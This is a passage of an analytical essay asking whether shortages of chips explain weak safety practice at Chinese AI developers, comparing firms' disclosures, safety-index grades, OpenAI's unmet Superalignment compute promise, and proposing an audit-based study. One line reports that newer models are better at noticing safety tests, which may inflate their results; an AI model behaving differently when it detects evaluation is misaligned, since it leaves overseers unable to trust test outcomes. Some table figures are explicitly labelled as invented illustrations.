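SemiAnalysis read 102 Chinese texts on AI and found that 86% of those by technical scientists discussed frontier risk, compared with 23% of those by officials. The percentages come from small groups of texts, and a scientist at an institute who writes about loss of control may have no influence over a company's budget. Still, the figures suggest that Chinese experts know about these risks and don't dismiss them. The gap between scientists and officials is also fairly consistent with the law, since officials write the rules and the rules are mostly about content.

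Aiming to build AGI doesn't seem to make Chinese developers worry about its dangers. Chorzempa points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. But Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, whereas China's political leaders have not started from that conclusion. A developer that thinks of AGI as a very capable worker will test whether the model can do the job, but has less reason to test whether it would resist being switched off.

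Beliefs about safety may depend on how many chips a developer has, as they seemed to for the Moonshot technicians who thought their company had too little compute to need safety research. Chinese officials likewise paid more attention to safety once Chinese models approached the frontier. If beliefs have other causes, extra chips would go to training and serving models, as before. A developer whose leaders did become worried would probably start with inexpensive work it could do with its existing chips, such as trying public jailbreaks on a new model.

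## Comparisons between companies and over time

Law, money, beliefs and chip supply all affect a company's safety practice at once, so evidence about one developer at one moment can't separate their effects. Comparing two developers, or one developer at two dates, sometimes can. If the chip shortage causes weak safety practice, companies with plenty of chips should have stronger safety practices than companies with few, and a company's practices should weaken after its supply tightens.

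A compute shortage should hurt large voluntary experiments most and hardly affect written policies or the tests that Chinese law requires. The number of chips a company owns is only a rough guide to how short of compute it is. Alibaba has more chips than DeepSeek, but it also has more customers to serve, so a safety researcher there might wait just as long for spare chips.

### Giants and start-ups in China

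SemiAnalysis's count of safety disclosures allows a comparison inside China, where all the companies face the same domestic law. Of the nine companies that China Economic Review lists, five are start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. They had published safety results for 20 of their 317 releases, or 6.3%. The four richer giants, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, had done so for 11 of 540, or 2.0%. The giants' lower rate is the opposite of what the chip explanation predicts, and a lack of money doesn't explain it either.

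Much of this gap could come from Alibaba's many Qwen variants, because SemiAnalysis counts each one as a release. The table shows how the gap might look if each model family counted once.

| Way of counting | Releases | With a safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups, as counted | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Giants, as counted | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Giants, if 400 Qwen models were 40 families | 180 | 11 | 6.1% |
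| The same, if six of the 11 results came from one Qwen family | 180 | 6 | 3.3% |

The figure of 400 comes from White's estimate of the number of Qwen models by April 2026, but the 40 families and the six results are invented. The start-ups' share would also change, since DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1. The gap between the two groups might therefore be large or close to zero. For the chip explanation to hold, the giants would have to be well ahead, and none of these recounts shows that.

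The two groups also released their models at different times. The count starts in 2021, but Moonshot, for example, has existed only since 2023. Some of the giants' releases date from years when hardly anyone published safety results, which lowers the giants' share.

A bigger problem is that companies can test a release without publishing the result. If the start-ups published half of their results and the giants a tenth, the start-ups would have tested 40 releases (13%) and the giants 110 (20%), which would reverse the order. A large company with more lawyers and a bigger reputation to protect might well publish less of what it finds. SemiAnalysis's numbers are therefore compatible with Labenz's impression that the big companies do more safety work than the start-ups.

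Alibaba ranked last of eight companies in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, behind both Z.ai and DeepSeek (Kulp 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*), although it is the best supplied with chips of the three. By July 2026 it was level with Z.ai and ahead of DeepSeek. No known change in the companies' chip supplies was large enough to explain both rankings.

### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai and DeepSeek are both short of chips, but Z.ai tells outsiders more than DeepSeek does. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, while DeepSeek did neither.

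Z.ai's answers describe its emergency planning. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company said it can roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and had tested this in the past year. It also said it had tested quickly restricting a model's abilities, held at least one live emergency drill, named an incident commander, and set up round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. These measures take staff time and planning but very little compute.

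DeepSeek has made more test results public than Z.ai, through its Nature supplement and the assessment it bought from Concordia AI. These results show how some of its models behave. Z.ai is more open about its procedures, but it has described its red-teaming without giving results.

A shortage that both companies share can't explain these differences. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong and sells mostly to businesses, so it has investors and customers who ask about risk. It also works closely with Concordia. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Z.ai, so it would be a useful comparison, but the institute doesn't grade it.

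The comparison is limited because outsiders don't know how many chips each company has. Z.ai is more open about its procedures than DeepSeek, but a much better chip supply is unlikely to be the reason, since Z.ai is on the US Entity List. DeepSeek hasn't published its chip numbers, so its supply could be better or worse than Z.ai's.

### xAI, Meta and Mistral

Outside China, xAI is the clearest case of a company with many chips and poor grades. CSIS used xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis as its example of a leading American training site. In December 2025 xAI ranked fourth in the index, just ahead of Z.ai. By July 2026 it had dropped to seventh, with an F overall, and a chip shortage is very unlikely to be the reason.

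The reviewers complained that xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model, and writing one doesn't require chips. xAI did slightly better than the Chinese companies on risk assessment, with a D- against their three Fs, because it published some biology and hacking results for Grok 4.1. The chip explanation would predict this small lead, but American disclosure rules could also account for it.

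Meta also had plenty of chips throughout this period, and its safety practice improved. Kulp reports that in 2025 Meta was the only American company in the index that didn't answer the survey. In 2026 it answered, published a detailed safety report on its Muse Spark model, and rose from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. Its practice therefore changed for some reason other than access to chips.

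The French developer Mistral is smaller than its American rivals, but US export controls don't bar it from buying advanced American chips. Mistral got the lowest score of the nine companies. The institute's evidence sheets have "Not Mentioned" under biological, chemical and hacking risks for both its flagship, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek's V4. Reviewers also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

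Mistral leaves these columns blank even though it isn't under export controls. This doesn't show that a lack of compute is harmless, because a company can also be short of chips when it can't afford more. It is also hard to separate the effects of export controls from those of limited money when comparing Chinese and American companies. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan attributed the Chinese start-ups' lack of compute to export controls, to weaker and scarcer Chinese chips, and to their having far less capital than American labs.

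Across the index, companies with more chips tend to get somewhat higher grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a great deal of compute and score well above everyone else. Without those three, the pattern is much weaker. The two remaining American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, but Meta's higher grade accounts for all of that difference. The top three also started publishing safety work earlier, which could be why they score higher.

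### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said the team never got anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for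 compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2% of the compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Even so, the promise was too vague to tell whether OpenAI was behind schedule when it closed the team. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. In a later letter, OpenAI described the promise as a commitment to AI safety, which could include other teams' work.

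The sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but their accounts agree with Leike's public one. They support the part of the scarcity argument about managers rationing safety compute when other teams want the same chips. But this happened at a company with far more chips than any of the five Chinese developers, so the accounts also suggest that having more chips doesn't end the rationing. A company's plans tend to grow with its supply, so its chips can be fully booked however many it has.

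The timing of the refusals also suggests a cause other than supply. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute. A sixth source said the trouble had begun earlier. If the five are right, the team lost compute because it no longer had Sutskever to argue for it.

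No source cited here gives a comparable account of a safety team at any of the five Chinese developers asking for chips and being refused. That could be because it hasn't happened, because no team has asked, or because nobody has told a journalist.

### Before and after changes in chip supply

Chip supply has changed several times since early 2025, which should allow before-and-after comparisons. The difficulty is that other things changed too.

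| Date | Chip supply | Safety results and disclosure | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–August 2025 | US freezes H20 sales, then says it will allow them again | DeepSeek releases R1-0528, then V3.1 | Nature reviews DeepSeek's R1 paper |
| April 2026 | H200 exports are legal but haven't begun | DeepSeek's V4 model card has no safety results | EU documentation rules apply |
| August 2026 | H200 shipments begin | DeepSeek releases a much safer version of V4 Pro | DeepSeek has new money; Beijing pays more attention to AI risk |
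| November 2026 | US restricts rented chips | Tencent's system card and Concordia's report on V4 Pro appear | American companies make distillation harder |

The H20 freeze is the most promising of these because it came suddenly and lasted only about three months. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, around six weeks after the freeze began, and V3.1 in August, after Nvidia had announced that sales would resume. CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, whereas it should have been less secure than V3.1 if the freeze had weakened safety work at once.

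However, the freeze only stopped new deliveries. DeepSeek kept the chips it already had, and it had probably done much of the work on R1-0528 before April. If a supply shock takes a few months to affect safety work, the effect should appear in V3.1, and the same test results would support the chip explanation. Nobody knows how long the delay is, so the comparison is at best weak evidence for either side.

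DeepSeek's improvement of V4 Pro in 2026 is better evidence. Concordia found the 13 August version much safer than the April one. H200 shipments to China began only in August, so those chips can have contributed little or nothing to the improvement. DeepSeek might have rented more chips abroad, but its recent funding and regulators' growing interest are at least as likely to explain it. Thorbecke thinks China's AI industry now finds it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

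The index scores also do not appear to follow chip supply consistently. DeepSeek's score rose after the H20 freeze ended, but it had fallen again by July 2026, when US policy on chip sales was looser than it had been for years.

Counts of research papers can mislead in the same way. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a Concordia count of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The 58% increase is weak evidence that more chips led to more safety research. Although June 2025 fell within the freeze and April 2026 didn't, H200s hadn't started to arrive by April. Most of the research groups are also at universities, so the count is of little use for judging the developers.

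Newer models are also better at noticing safety tests, as Chow reported, so part of any improvement in their results may come from that.

The November rule on rented chips could become the best test, but it is too early to use it. Tencent and Concordia must have done most of the work for their November publications before the rule took effect, and some data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence. MiniMax's M4, released in December, probably also reflects the compute supply before the rule.

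The rule's effects are also hard to isolate because of its timing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Chinese labs as facing export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation at the same time, and reports that their models may fall up to nine months behind. If Moonshot tests its next flagship less thoroughly, that could be because it had too few chips, because it moved staff from testing to replacing the data it used to get by distillation, or because its managers decided that a model nine months behind the best doesn't need much testing.

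There are also very few cases. Five developers and four changes in supply allow at most 20 comparisons, and nearly all of them lack comparable safety measurements from before and after the change. Four of the five developers have no public series of results from the same tester using the same tests. With so little data, a change of leadership at one company or one model that scored well by chance could determine the result.

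### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would start by auditing compute and staff. Each developer would let an independent auditor read its job records, which show how many chips each task used and for how long. The auditor would sort the work into categories agreed in advance, such as pre-release tests, safety research, filters on live services and legally required content checks. The same records could show how many people worked in each category. The definitions would have to be stricter than OpenAI's promise, specifying the total, the period and what counts.

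The auditor would also record every request for safety compute, how long the team waited and whether managers refused the request. These records would distinguish teams that can't get chips from teams that don't want any.

Companies that rent chips abroad would be reluctant to reveal how many they have, since US authorities might use the information against their suppliers. The auditor could therefore keep the totals secret and publish only shares and percentage changes. DeepSeek has already accepted an outside assessment by Concordia that it couldn't edit, though that assessment didn't cover internal records.

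The second part would test the models from outside, with and without each developer's filters. The testers would use a secret set of questions, give every attack the same amount of time, and repeat the tests at busy and quiet hours. If they asked 1,000 questions before a change and 1,000 after, and about 10% of the answers were unsafe, a difference in the unsafe rate of less than about 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

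Comparisons with American models should pair models of similar ability. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so comparing those two would be fairer than comparing GLM-5.2 with the newest Claude.

The study would take its first measurements before the February deadline and repeat them for at least a year, because the effects may be slow. It would compare developers that lose a lot of rented compute with developers that lose little. In an invented example, one developer of each kind starts with 100,000 chip-weeks per quarter and spends 1% of them on safety.

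| | Total compute after the rule | Safety compute before | Safety compute after | Safety share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that rented heavily abroad | 60,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.5% |
| Company that rented little | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9% |

The first company's safety compute fell by 700 chip-weeks. The second company lost no chips but still cut its safety share to 0.9%, perhaps because of an industry-wide change. The first company would have lost 100 chip-weeks if it had made only that cut. With its smaller fleet, a 0.9% share would have left 540 chip-weeks for safety, so having less compute overall explains another 360 of the loss. The remaining 240 were lost because its managers cut safety more than they cut everything else, and this part of the loss is the best evidence for the scarcity argument.

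This calculation assumes that the two companies would have changed in the same way without the rule. That is doubtful if the first company also relied more on distillation, so the study would have to record how much each company used it. The required content checks provide another test of the assumption, because a shortage should reduce voluntary safety work much more than these checks. If both fall equally, managers are probably cutting everything. If only the voluntary work falls at companies that kept all their chips, something other than a chip shortage is the cause.

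The study should also continue if supply improves, for example because the Bureau of Industry and Security grants licences for rented chips. Continuing it would directly test whether managers restore safety work once they have more chips. Even a careful study of five developers might produce an unclear answer, but the records of refused requests would be informative even for a single company.
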